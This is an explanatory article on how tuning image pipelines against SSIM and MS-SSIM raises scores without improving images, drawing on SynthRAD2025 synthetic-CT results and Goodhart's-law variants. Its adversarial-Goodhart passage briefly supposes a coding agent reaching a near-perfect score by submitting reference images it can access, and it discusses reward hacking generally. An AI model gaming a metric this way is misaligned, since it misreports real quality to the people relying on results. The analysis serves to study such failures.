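# Optimising a structural-similarity score in automated image pipelines: how the number rises while the images do not improve

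## Structural similarity as a stand-in for image quality

The structural similarity index measure (SSIM) scores how closely an image matches a reference image, with 1 meaning the two are identical. Its inventors wanted to predict how good a compressed photograph would look to people. Developers now use it to evaluate software that converts one kind of medical scan into another, rebuilds pictures from incomplete measurements, or generates drawings and video. They also adjust that software to raise the score, which can rise without the images looking better or being more useful.

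In radiotherapy, for example, a hospital calculates how much radiation each part of the body will absorb before treating a tumour. The calculation depends on the electron density of the tissue, which computed tomography (CT) provides, and *SynthRAD2025 Grand Challenge dataset* (2025) describes CT as the gold standard for treatment planning for this reason. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows soft tissue more clearly but carries no electron density information. Research groups therefore train neural networks to turn a patient's MRI scan into a synthetic CT, an estimate of what that patient's CT scan would have shown. This kind of conversion is called image translation.

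*Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of SynthRAD2025, a public contest to build these networks. The organisers gathered 890 pairs of MRI and CT scans for the MRI track. Entrants trained their networks on some of the pairs, and a scoring program compared their synthetic CTs for other patients with the real ones. One of the scores was MS-SSIM, which combines SSIM values from several image resolutions.

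This pipeline is meant to produce a radiation plan that delivers the right dose. While tuning the network, developers use MS-SSIM as a proxy metric for that goal. It is easy to compute, but its formula does not include dose.

Image pipelines also differ in purpose. Perceptual quality is how good an image looks to people, and task quality is how well it serves its use. *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a synthetic brain MRI for finding tumours. Healthy tissue may look slightly different from the real scan without doing harm, as long as a reader still recognises it as healthy. Conversely, a network tuned for one task may produce images with a fake appearance that does not harm the task but misleads a doctor who looks at them directly.

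### Where SSIM came from

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Image Quality Assessment* that when people are the final viewers, the only correct way to measure quality is to ask people, but that this usually takes too much time and money. The standard substitute was mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in two images. MSE is easy to calculate, but it measures the size of the errors without distinguishing between different kinds.

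Wang and colleagues showed the weakness of MSE with a photograph of a boat. They damaged it in five ways and adjusted each version to have an MSE of 210. The versions with shifted brightness and stretched contrast still looked good, and their SSIM scores were 0.99 and 0.92. The blurred and heavily compressed versions looked poor and scored 0.71 and 0.69. The fifth version, covered in black and white specks, scored 0.77.

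The formula compares the average brightness, contrast, and structure of small patches at the same position in both images. Structure here means the pattern of light and dark once brightness and contrast are factored out. The score is the average over all patches. It is based on the hypothesis that human vision has adapted to extract structure from a scene, so lost structure should roughly predict lost quality.

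To test SSIM, Wang and colleagues collected human ratings of 344 compressed images made from 29 photographs. SSIM predicted the ratings better than the three rival measures on every criterion they used. This evidence is solid but narrow, because all the damage came from two compression methods and nobody had adjusted the images to score well. Yet their paper lists tuning algorithms and their settings as an intended use of a quality metric, alongside monitoring and benchmarking.

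Developers adopted SSIM in image pipelines because, once a reference image exists, the score takes very little computation, needs no human and is the same every time. Its maximum is 1, reached only when the images match exactly, which makes it easy to report. *M3-Score* (2026) calls it the standard metric for paired images in medical synthesis, but also cites real scans whose quality SSIM misjudged, including some with local structural errors that it missed. Dohmen and colleagues cite a review in which 84% of the studies that synthesised MR images used SSIM. They hold that human readers should validate such methods for patient safety, and acknowledge that this takes a lot of time and money.

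### How a pipeline puts pressure on the score

A score that merely describes finished images does little harm. It begins to shape them when developers use it to make choices, and they can do so at several points:

- The training loss. A network learns by adjusting its internal weights to reduce a number called the loss, and developers can write SSIM into that number. The SynthRAD2025 teams DeepSyn, Faking_it and RicardoBrioso all did.
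- The choice of checkpoint. Training produces many saved versions of a network, and developers may keep the one with the highest SSIM on a set of validation images.
- The search over settings. Developers, or a search program, try many learning rates, image sizes and loss weights and keep the combination that scores best.
- An agent that edits code. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, built a system of language-model agents that write programs, test them and build on the best-scoring designs. Their task was a logic problem, but the same cycle works with an image score.
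- The leaderboard. For three and a half months SynthRAD2025 entrants could submit validation results twice a week and see their image similarity on a public ranking. In the MRI track 40 teams made 228 valid submissions.

Only the training loss requires a differentiable formula. Other uses need only the score, so a team can leave SSIM out of its loss, as most SynthRAD2025 teams did, and still tune for it. The contest's leaderboard also showed how well organ outlines matched, but not dose. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that participants "primarily optimized against image-based validation signals", which may have favoured methods tuned to similarity.

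### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For SSIM, the regularity is that higher-scoring images tend to look better.

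A related term from AI research is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the target. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a risk of optimising any proxy. Dohmen and colleagues list underestimated blur among the known weaknesses of SSIM. If a training procedure drifts towards blurry output because blur lowers the score too little, that is reward hacking, even if nobody intended it.

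*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In its basic model, a decision-maker cannot observe the target directly, so they keep only the options whose metric exceeds a threshold.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the metric equals the target plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happened to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. In the MRI track of SynthRAD2025, the top four entries had MS-SSIM values between 0.931 and 0.936. The team MixCT had the lowest of the four, but its difference from BreizhCT, at 0.935, was not statistically significant, and it reproduced organ outlines better than any other entry. Picking a winner by differences in the third decimal place would have depended largely on luck.

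A result of Majka and El-Mhamdi gives the size of the effect for bell-curve distributions. Suppose the score is the target, with variance *a*, plus independent noise with variance *b*. Among options with a very high score *m*, the expected value of the target is then about *m* × *a*/(*a* + *b*). If quality has three times the variance of the noise, about three quarters of an extreme score comes from quality on average, and the rest from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact metric, though on its own it only shrinks the gain.

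In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the target over the ordinary range of cases, but optimisation pushes the output into a range where the relationship no longer holds. CW-SSIM, a variant of SSIM that is insensitive to small shifts and rotations, is an example. That tolerance is sensible for comparing two slightly misaligned scans, but Dohmen and colleagues caution that it may permit unnatural results when developers optimise a model against CW-SSIM, presumably because parts of the image can then move without penalty.

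In causal Goodhart, the person using the metric intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the target. The simplest form is metric manipulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a teacher who changes students' grades, raising their scores without teaching them anything. A user can do this to SSIM by accident through one of its settings. The formula includes small constants to prevent division by numbers near zero, and these grow with the square of the "data range", the span of pixel values that the user specifies. If that range is far too large, the constants dominate the formula and SSIM approaches 1 almost regardless of the images. Dohmen and colleagues note that the scikit-image software library uses a default range of 2 for images stored as decimals. For images that run from 0 to 1, this makes the constants four times as large as they should be.

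Preprocessing can have a similar effect. *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* adjusted the intensity distribution of each synthetic MRI to match the real one before computing SSIM. MRI intensities have no fixed scale, and the adjustment was meant to remove leftover differences in scale. But it uses the real MRI, which a hospital relying on the synthetic one would not have. A team that added this step halfway through a project could see its SSIM rise without any change to the network.

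Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. In an image contest, the second party is an entrant who wants the prize. Anyone holding the test patients' real CTs could submit them and get a nearly perfect score, so SynthRAD2025 barred its organisers and data providers from competing. A coding agent told to raise SSIM could take the same shortcut if it had access to the reference images. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models tuned against a learned score, set this variant aside because its models were too weak for such strategies, but it expected that later systems might be capable of them.

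### What happens to the target when the score rises

When tuning raises a pipeline's SSIM score, image quality may improve, stay the same, or get worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimising a metric is useless for the target it stands in for, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a "benign" case, in which the metric gradually loses its correlation with the target but the target keeps improving.

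Whether raising the metric also improves the target depends largely on how often the metric is badly wrong. If large discrepancies between the two are extremely rare, as under a bell curve, raising the metric still improves the target. If they are merely uncommon, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme discrepancy than from extreme quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of this second kind in which large discrepancies also tend to accompany poor values of the target, and the target falls to its minimum as the metric rises.

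These proofs concern metrics that can rise without limit, whereas SSIM stops at 1. An output that scores exactly 1 is identical to the reference image, so a perfect score means the output is the desired image, provided the reference is sound. No SynthRAD2025 entry reached 1. At 0.93, the location of the remaining errors is what matters. Rogowski and colleagues found them concentrated at the edges of bone and air, from which they carry along the beam path and disturb proton treatment more than photon (X-ray) treatment.

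The contest's MRI results show all three outcomes. The pass rates below are the share of the irradiated region where the dose calculated on the synthetic CT agreed with the dose on the real CT, within a tolerance of 2% and 2 mm. The baseline treats the whole body as water.

| Entry | MS-SSIM | Photon pass rate | Proton pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoalAI | 0.936 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSyn | 0.913 | 98.1% | 79.2% |
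| imi-graz | 0.825 | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| SEU & Rennes | 0.788 | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Water baseline | 0.466 | 78.1% | 59.6% |

KoalAI has a higher MS-SSIM than DeepSyn and a proton result about five points better, but its photon result is nearly the same. Imi-graz also has a higher MS-SSIM than SEU & Rennes, but both of its dose results are much lower. Its proton result was worse than that of an image with the body filled with water.

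The table compares different networks rather than one network before and after tuning, so it cannot prove that optimisation caused the harm. It does show what a hospital could lose by choosing a network on MS-SSIM alone. The score still has some value. In the contest's other track, where networks converted the lower-quality CT scans taken on treatment machines, Rogowski and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between MS-SSIM and the photon pass rate. In the MRI track, the link between image similarity and dose was only moderate. Other dose measures, which summarise how much radiation the tumour and nearby organs receive, had almost no correlation with image similarity in either track.

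Telling the three outcomes apart requires held-out evaluation, a test on data or judgements that had no influence on tuning. New data alone may be enough when the search score already measures the target reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues, for example, re-tested their winning program on new problem instances and confirmed that it was still far faster than a tuned baseline. For images, testing on new patients will show whether a network has adapted too closely to the validation scans, but it won't expose a wrong data range, which inflates SSIM on new patients just as it did on the old ones. Detecting that error also requires a different measure, such as the dose calculations that SynthRAD2025 added in its final test phase, or human readers' judgements. These measures are no longer held out once a team starts revising its network in response to the results.

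## How the score is computed and which errors it rewards

When developers tune a pipeline on SSIM, the errors that remain are mostly those that lower the score only slightly, mainly blur. The SSIM formula gives a smooth image a higher score than an image with realistic detail in slightly the wrong places.

### The three terms

SSIM slides a small window across both images and compares the patches inside it. In the original version the window covers 11 × 11 pixels, and pixels near its centre count more than those at its edge. At each position the program calculates five numbers. The means μᵣ and μₒ give the average brightness of the reference patch and the output patch. The standard deviations σᵣ and σₒ measure how much the pixels in each patch vary around that average. The covariance σᵣₒ is high when both patches are bright and dark in the same places.

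Three terms use these numbers:

- luminance = (2μᵣμₒ + C₁) / (μᵣ² + μₒ² + C₁)
- contrast = (2σᵣσₒ + C₂) / (σᵣ² + σₒ² + C₂)
- structure = (σᵣₒ + C₃) / (σᵣσₒ + C₃)

The structure term is almost the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it depends on whether the patterns match and hardly at all on how strong they are. Each term equals 1 when the patches agree. The score at each position is the product of the terms, and the program averages these scores over the image.

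Developers usually set C₃ to half of C₂. The contrast and structure terms then merge, and the formula becomes:

SSIM = luminance × (2σᵣₒ + C₂) / (σᵣ² + σₒ² + C₂)

The original program and every widely used successor calculate this form, according to *MB-SSIM* (2026), which proposes a variant that developers can adjust to viewing conditions.

The constants depend on the data range *L*: C₁ is (0.01 × *L*)² and C₂ is (0.03 × *L*)². Ordinary 8-bit images have pixel values from 0 to 255, so *L* is 255, C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ is about 58.5. *DSSIM* (2022) notes that with all the constants at zero, the formula becomes the universal quality index, the predecessor of SSIM. For images without negative pixel values, a score below 0 is rare in practice and requires a negative covariance, which means the output tends to be dark where the reference is bright.

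### Why a smooth guess beats realistic texture

Suppose a network has to restore a patch of hair from a low-resolution photograph. The input shows the shading and general direction of the strands, but not where each strand lies. The reference patch is *m* + *u*, where *m* is the part the network can predict and *u* is the rest. In an MRI scan, *u* would also include scanner noise. Let *m* and *u* be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 50, and let the network match the reference's average brightness, so that the luminance term is 1.

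If the network outputs only *m*, the output patch looks smooth. Its covariance with the reference is 50, because the two patches share only *m*. The reference has a variance of 100 and the output has a variance of 50. The score is (2 × 50 + 58.5) / (100 + 50 + 58.5), or 0.76.

The network could instead add a texture *t* that looks like real hair and has the right variance, 50. The network can't determine where the real strands are, so *t* is uncorrelated with the reference. The covariance stays at 50, so the numerator doesn't change. The variance of the output rises to 100, which increases the denominator and lowers the score to 0.61.

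| Output | Output variance | Covariance with reference | Contrast term | Structure term | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* (smooth) | 50 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| *m* + *t* (invented texture) | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1.29 × *m* (smooth, stretched) | 83 | 64.5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| *m* + *u* (the real patch) | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The texture raises the contrast term but lowers the structure term by much more. Stretching the smooth patch, by multiplying its deviations from the average by 1.29, raises the contrast term without lowering the structure term. This brings the score to 0.78, the highest any multiplier can achieve here, but adds no detail. Invented texture at full strength would need a correlation of about 0.38 with the real detail to score as well as the unstretched smooth patch. An optimiser that cannot reach that correlation scores higher by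 leaving the texture out and slightly exaggerating the contrast.

Mean squared error also favours smoothness, and the two measures are closely related. Otero, La Torre and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging*, show that for patches with an average of zero, 1 − SSIM equals the squared difference between the patches divided by the sum of their squared sizes plus a constant. This makes 1 − SSIM a squared error relative to the amount of local variation. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, cite an earlier comparison in which R² between squared error and SSIM without its constants ranged from 0.93 to 1. The two measures differ slightly on the stretched patch. Its squared error is 54, compared with 50 for the plain smooth patch, so only SSIM rewards the stretching.

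Whether SSIM should penalise *t* depends on what the image is for. Someone looking at a portrait would probably prefer plausible hair to a smear. A radiologist may prefer the smear, since invented texture can hide a lesion or resemble one. Plausible content that is absent from the real subject is called a hallucination, and giving it a low score is reasonable in medicine. But SSIM rewards a patch that is missing real detail, which can be just as dangerous for a diagnosis.

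A small misalignment between output and reference has the same effect as invented texture, because correct detail in the wrong place no longer correlates with the reference. Misalignment is common in virtual staining, where a network predicts how a tissue sample would look under a different chemical stain. The reference usually comes from a neighbouring slice of the specimen, where the cells lie in slightly different positions. *PGVMS* (2026), which presents a virtual staining method, tested the effect of blurring away the mismatched detail. Filters of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels raised SSIM step by step, although fine structures disappeared. They also raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic version of mean squared error on which higher is better.

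SSIM penalises blur only lightly, even when the images are perfectly aligned. In *Elastic3D* (2025), which converts ordinary video into stereo, SSIM fell slowly as blur increased, while an error based on matching points between the two images rose sharply. This matters most when the purpose of the image is to show fine detail. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Mitigation of Spatially-Variant System Blur in Ultra-High-Resolution CT* (2026) cites work on sharpening scans of spongy bone, where doctors want to measure the thickness and number of the struts. In that work, measures based on local brightness gradients correlated with the accuracy of those measurements, but SSIM did not.

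### Flat areas, edges and dark regions

Because SSIM divides by the local variance, the same error lowers the score more in flat areas than around strong edges. Adding random noise with a variance of 100 to an otherwise perfect output lowers the score to 0.37 in a flat area, where the reference has no variation, but only to 0.98 across a strong edge with a variance of 2,500.

An optimiser can therefore raise its score a lot by cleaning up flat areas, and it loses little if this damages the edges. This probably explains a result in *QICOM* (2026), which presents software for evaluating image quality. Stronger filtering gave a higher SSIM than milder filtering, but it also increased the squared error and the error in fine detail, and moved the texture further from the clean reference.

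Plain averaging adds to the problem, since each pixel of empty background counts as much as a pixel of the subject. If 60% of an image is background that matches perfectly and the subject scores only 0.5, the whole image scores 0.8. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) describes this problem in rendered views of 3D reconstructions, where default SSIM tends to be high even if the reconstruction is poor. The researchers therefore gave background pixels a weight of zero.

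The luminance term is far too strict in dark regions. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared plain grey images, so that only this term could affect the score. A black image and one with a pixel value of 2 look the same to most people but score only 0.62, while white and a light grey of 200 are easy to tell apart but score 0.97. If the reference image is black, a pixel value of 26 already brings the score close to zero, and the remaining 90% of the brightness range makes almost no difference. A pipeline tuned on dark images can therefore end up reducing differences that nobody sees.

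Colour errors can leave the score unchanged, because programs commonly convert colour images to grey before computing SSIM and many different colours share the same grey value. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller produced pairs of visibly different colours that scored about 0.99. They also found the opposite failure with very fine patterns. Two checkerboards of single black and white pixels, one the inverse of the other, have a structure term of almost −1 even though they can be indistinguishable at normal viewing distance.

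These cases bear on the old claim that SSIM reflects how human vision works. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021), co-written by SSIM's co-inventor Alan Bovik, restates the case for it. Under Weber's law, the smallest change in brightness that people notice is proportional to the existing brightness. Similarly, SSIM's luminance term depends almost entirely on the percentage by which the output patch is brighter than the reference, provided that C₁ is small compared with μᵣ². The contrast term depends on the relative change in contrast in the same way, which matches the finding that people notice distortions less in busy areas.

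Nilsson and Akenine-Möller had objected the year before that both effects concern a stimulus and its background within one image, whereas SSIM compares patches from two images. They also quoted what the inventors had written earlier about the universal quality index, that "no human visual system model is explicitly employed". The objection is a good one, and the condition about C₁ fails in the dark regions where SSIM behaves worst. But the objection concerns the theory behind SSIM, and most users rely on the score's measured agreement with human ratings.

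That agreement depends heavily on the kind of damage. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested SSIM on LIVE, a collection of photographs with five kinds of damage, and on TID2013, which has 24. Using one common program, they found a rank correlation between SSIM and human ratings of 0.93 on LIVE and 0.63 on TID2013. A tuned pipeline may well produce damage that neither collection contains, and the correlation may not hold there.

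### Comparing at several scales, and ignoring small shifts

MS-SSIM was the image score in SynthRAD2025. To compute it, a program shrinks both images by half four times, which gives five scales. It calculates the combined contrast and structure term, here called CS, at every scale, and the luminance term only at the coarsest. Then it multiplies the results, each raised to a fixed power:

MS-SSIM = luminance₅^0.1333 × CS₁^0.0448 × CS₂^0.2856 × CS₃^0.3001 × CS₄^0.2363 × CS₅^0.1333

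Scale 1, the full resolution, has by far the smallest exponent. If CS falls to 0.5 at that scale only, MS-SSIM drops by 3%, whereas the same fall at the third scale lowers it by 19%. People looking at a photograph from a normal distance may care little about the finest scale, so the exponents make sense for that use. But in a pipeline that should preserve the texture of bone or tissue, they penalise the loss of fine detail even less than ordinary SSIM does.

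The fractional powers also cause a problem when CS is negative, because a negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller warn that software may then return an undefined result. They got negative CS values from patterns as simple as a small gradient and its mirror image.

Complex-wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM) tackles the misalignment problem. It breaks each image down into small wave patterns of different sizes and directions. A complex number describes each pattern: its magnitude gives the strength of the pattern, and its angle, or phase, gives the exact position. For a group of neighbouring coefficients *c*ᵢ in one image and *d*ᵢ in the other, the score is:

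CW-SSIM = (2 |Σ *c*ᵢ conj(*d*ᵢ)| + K) / (Σ |*c*ᵢ|² + Σ |*d*ᵢ|² + K)

Here conj means the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the angle, and K is a small constant. When an image moves by a pixel or two, the angles of neighbouring coefficients all change by about the same amount. Taking the absolute value of the sum removes this shared change, so the score stays near 1.

### Settings that change the score

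Doubling the data range *L* can nearly double a score without any change to the images. Suppose an output patch is flat, and the reference patch has the same average and a variance of 100. The covariance is zero, so the score is C₂ / (100 + C₂), which is 0.37 when *L* is 255. Doubling *L* to 510 quadruples C₂ to about 234 and raises the score to 0.70.

Software packages choose *L* differently. The scikit-image default is 2, which is the range when pixel values run from −1 to 1. The torchmetrics library subtracts the lowest value in either image from the highest value in either. This fits the data, but it lets the output influence its own score. Suppose the images run from 0 to 255 and the output contains one stray pixel with a value of 510. *L* doubles, which makes the constants more lenient even in windows that don't include the stray pixel. In an image of 240 × 240 pixels, those are more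 than 99% of the windows.

Dohmen and colleagues cite a proposal to fix *L* for a whole dataset, so that one unusual image cannot change it. They also describe an alternative proposal to rescale images from 0 to 1 and reduce both constants to 0.00000001. With constants that small, the flat patch above would score almost zero. SSIM values from two studies can therefore be compared only if both studies state the range and the constants.

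Adding the same number to every pixel in both images also changes the luminance term. Patches with averages of 10 and 20 have a luminance term of 0.80. After adding 100 to both, the term is 0.996, although the difference between them is still 10. Researchers often rescale MRI scans so that their average is zero. The patch averages can then have opposite signs, which can make the luminance term negative.

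Programs also differ in other ways, which is why Venkataramanan and colleagues call SSIM a "bendable ruler". They ran a dozen versions with default settings on the same images and videos and compared the scores with human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for some of these versions.

| Software | Window | Shrinks large images first | TID2013 images | LIVE videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
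| LIBVMAF | 11 × 11, weighted towards the centre | Yes | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Scikit-Video | User's choice, equal weights | Yes | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FFmpeg | 8 × 8, equal weights | No | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| TensorFlow | Weighted towards the centre | No | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| MATLAB | Weighted towards the centre | No | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| HDRTools | 8 × 8, equal weights | No | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The best versions of SSIM shrink large images before comparing them, as its inventors recommended, and Venkataramanan and colleagues attribute these versions' better performance to this step. The drawback for tuning is that shrinking removes much of the fine detail that the optimiser might otherwise have to get right. Sources also disagree on scikit-image's default window size. Venkataramanan and colleagues list 11 × 11 pixels, while *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives 7.

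### A test on damaged brain scans

Dohmen and colleagues examined the effects of these properties on medical images. They took MRI slices from 100 patients with brain tumours and damaged each slice in 11 ways, at five strengths. Some of the damage imitated scanner faults, such as stripes, and some imitated errors of image translation, such as invented structures. They then compared every damaged slice with its original using 11 similarity measures. They also ran a tumour-outlining program on both versions and calculated how well the outlines overlapped.

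Six experienced researchers sorted trial images by how usable they were, to make the strengths of damage comparable. The weakest damage was meant to be barely visible, and the strongest was meant to make any diagnosis impossible. The scores below are medians over all patients and strengths, and 1 is a perfect match in every column.

| Damage | SSIM | MS-SSIM | CW-SSIM | Tumour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
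| Blur | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Replaced structures | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Local stretching | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Shifted position | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Random noise | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Stripes | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Shifted brightness | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Blur had the highest SSIM of the 11 kinds of damage and barely lowered MS-SSIM or CW-SSIM, which agrees with the arithmetic above. MS-SSIM also penalised noise and stripes only lightly, which mostly affect fine detail. Developers who switch from SSIM to MS-SSIM for a stricter test would get a more lenient one for these faults.

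The results were more worrying when the researchers replaced part or all of one half of the brain image with a mirror image of the other half. Most patients had a tumour on one side only, so this often added a second tumour or removed the real one. SSIM was still 0.95 because most of the slice was unchanged or contained similar tissue. A network that adds a false tumour or erases a real one could therefore rank above one whose output is only noisy.

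SSIM penalised small shifts much more heavily. Moving the slice by 1% of its width and height, or 2.4 pixels, is hardly visible, but it lowered SSIM to 0.83, below the 0.88 for the strongest local stretching. CW-SSIM, which is designed to tolerate small shifts, was 0.98 for the same shift but fell sharply for larger ones. A network trained to maximise SSIM on imperfectly aligned pairs can limit such losses by blurring its output.

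Some of the low scores in the table do not indicate a fault in SSIM. Rescaling the images before comparison removes the brightness shift completely, and Dohmen and colleagues recommend this for MRI. Tumour overlap is low for the shifted slices mostly because the outlines moved with the image.

The comparison between kinds of damage depends on how well their strengths were matched. The six researchers judged 8-bit versions of the scans, and the team then estimated the corresponding settings for the full range of MRI values, but nobody rated the final images. All the slices showed brains on an empty background set to zero, which Dohmen and colleagues acknowledge strongly affects SSIM. The exact scores may therefore not carry over to other scans, but no plausible adjustment of the strengths would make 0.95 a sensible score for images in which tumours appear or vanish.

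Reporting PSNR alongside SSIM does not solve the problem, because PSNR also favoured blurred images in this test. The review that found SSIM in 84% of studies synthesising MR images found PSNR in 61%. Learned measures, such as LPIPS and DISTS, compare images using the internal features of a trained neural network, and they were only a partial remedy. DISTS was among the measures that reacted most to blur, but both gave replaced structures some of their best scores for any damage, 0.04 and 0.05, where 0 means a perfect match.

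The tumour outlines did reveal the replaced structures, and the overlap fell further as the researchers replaced more of the brain. Dohmen and colleagues therefore call such a task extremely useful for evaluation, provided someone has first checked that the outlining program works. Among similarity scores, they recommend combining SSIM, LPIPS, mean squared error and normalised mutual information, which measures how well the pixel values of one image predict those of the other. They advise adding CW-SSIM where small misalignments are acceptable.

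## Training a network to maximise the score

When developers put SSIM into the training loss, each training step adjusts the network's weights to raise the score, and the score nearly always rises. Whether people prefer the resulting images depends on the task, the loss SSIM is compared with, and how good the images already were.

### From a score to a loss

During training, a program calculates a loss, such as 1 − SSIM, for each output image. It also calculates how much the loss would change if any one output pixel became slightly brighter. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to work back through the network and calculate how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a training run may repeat it hundreds of thousands of times.

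SSIM suits gradient descent because its slopes are cheap to calculate. Consider a patch of *N* equally weighted pixels whose average brightness already matches the reference. Let *r* and *o* be the amounts by which one pixel differs from the patch average in the reference and in the output, and let *S* be the current score of the patch. Then:

slope of *S* at that pixel = 2 × (*r* − *S* × *o*) / (*N* × (σᵣ² + σₒ² + C₂))

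Usually many references fit the same input, and the network has to give one output for all of them, so *o* cannot equal *r* every time and the average score stays below 1. If those references have similar variances, the slopes cancel out when *o* is the average of the possible values of *r*, divided by *S*. The network therefore learns to output an average of the plausible images, with its contrast slightly exaggerated. For the patch of hair described above, dividing by the score of 0.776 gives the multiplier of 1.29.

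### Why agreement with human ratings is not enough

Developers usually pick a metric for training because it agrees with human ratings. Most of those ratings come from collections of artificially damaged photographs, such as LIVE and TID2013. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) checked how well the agreement holds for images produced by restoration software. The rank correlation between MS-SSIM and human ratings was 0.93 on the LIVE photographs, but 0.80 on one collection of enlarged photographs, 0.32 on one of deblurred photographs and 0.25 on one of denoised photographs.

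That software may not have been tuned on MS-SSIM. Training on the metric makes the problem worse, because gradient descent moves the output towards any image with a higher score, including kinds of image that no rating collection contains. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. Ding and colleagues compare the results to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an image classifier. Those inputs usually contain a change too small for people to see that alters the classifier's answer, whereas here the change is obvious to people but barely affects the score.

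Their first test shows this without a network. They tested 17 full-reference metrics on the simplest possible task, recovering a reference image that was available for direct comparison. They started from random noise or a heavily compressed copy of the reference and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to improve the score. The score improved substantially for every metric. With MS-SSIM, DISTS and a few others, the pixels converged on the reference, but with many of the rest, the final image looked worse than the compressed copy.

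The difference is how much information a metric discards. A metric converts each image into a set of measurements and compares those, so if different images can have identical measurements, a perfect score does not guarantee the right image. One of the failed metrics, GTI-CNN, uses a neural network that repeatedly shrinks the image and sets negative values to zero, so that small geometric changes do not affect the result. The information this discards turned out to affect how the image looks. MS-SSIM works almost directly on pixels and discards very little.

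### Eleven metrics and 44 networks

Ding and colleagues dropped the metrics that did badly in this test and those that closely resembled another. They kept ten and added mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel differences. They then trained a network on each of the 11 metrics for each of four tasks:

- removing strong random noise from a photograph;
- sharpening a photograph blurred by movement;
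- enlarging a photograph to four times its width and height, known as super-resolution;
- compressing a photograph to at most 0.25 bits per pixel.

This made 44 networks. The team first trained each one on MAE, using 4,744 high-quality photographs, then continued training it on its assigned metric and tested it on 20 other photographs. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric had the best average result on that metric. The exception was the deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE. The optimisation had therefore worked, so poor training could not explain any disappointing images.

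To find out how the images looked, the team recruited 25 people aged 18 to 22 for a forced-choice comparison. Each screen showed the reference image between the outputs of two networks, and the participant chose the better output. Participants could zoom in and take as long as they liked. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs. The table shows some of the results. The task columns give scores fitted to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a lead of 1 means people would choose that output about 73% of the time. The second column gives each metric's rank correlation with the human ratings in TID2013.

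| Metric used for training | Agreement on TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| GMSD | 0.82 | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
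| MAE | not given | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |

A metric's agreement with existing ratings was a poor predictor of how well it worked as a training objective. VSI, which gives more weight to the parts of an image that attract attention, had the highest agreement in the table, yet people consistently preferred the outputs of networks trained on MAE to those of networks trained on VSI. LPIPS had the lowest agreement but came second on three of the four tasks.

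MS-SSIM had no statistically significant advantage over MAE on any task, although it predicts the ratings in existing collections far better. Its largest lead was 0.18, which corresponds to people choosing its output about 54% of the time. With only 20 test photographs, the study could have missed a real advantage of that size, but a developer would gain little from it. Both sets of networks also started with training on MAE, which may have kept them similar. That can't be the whole explanation, because the LPIPS and DISTS networks started the same way and ended up far ahead on three tasks.

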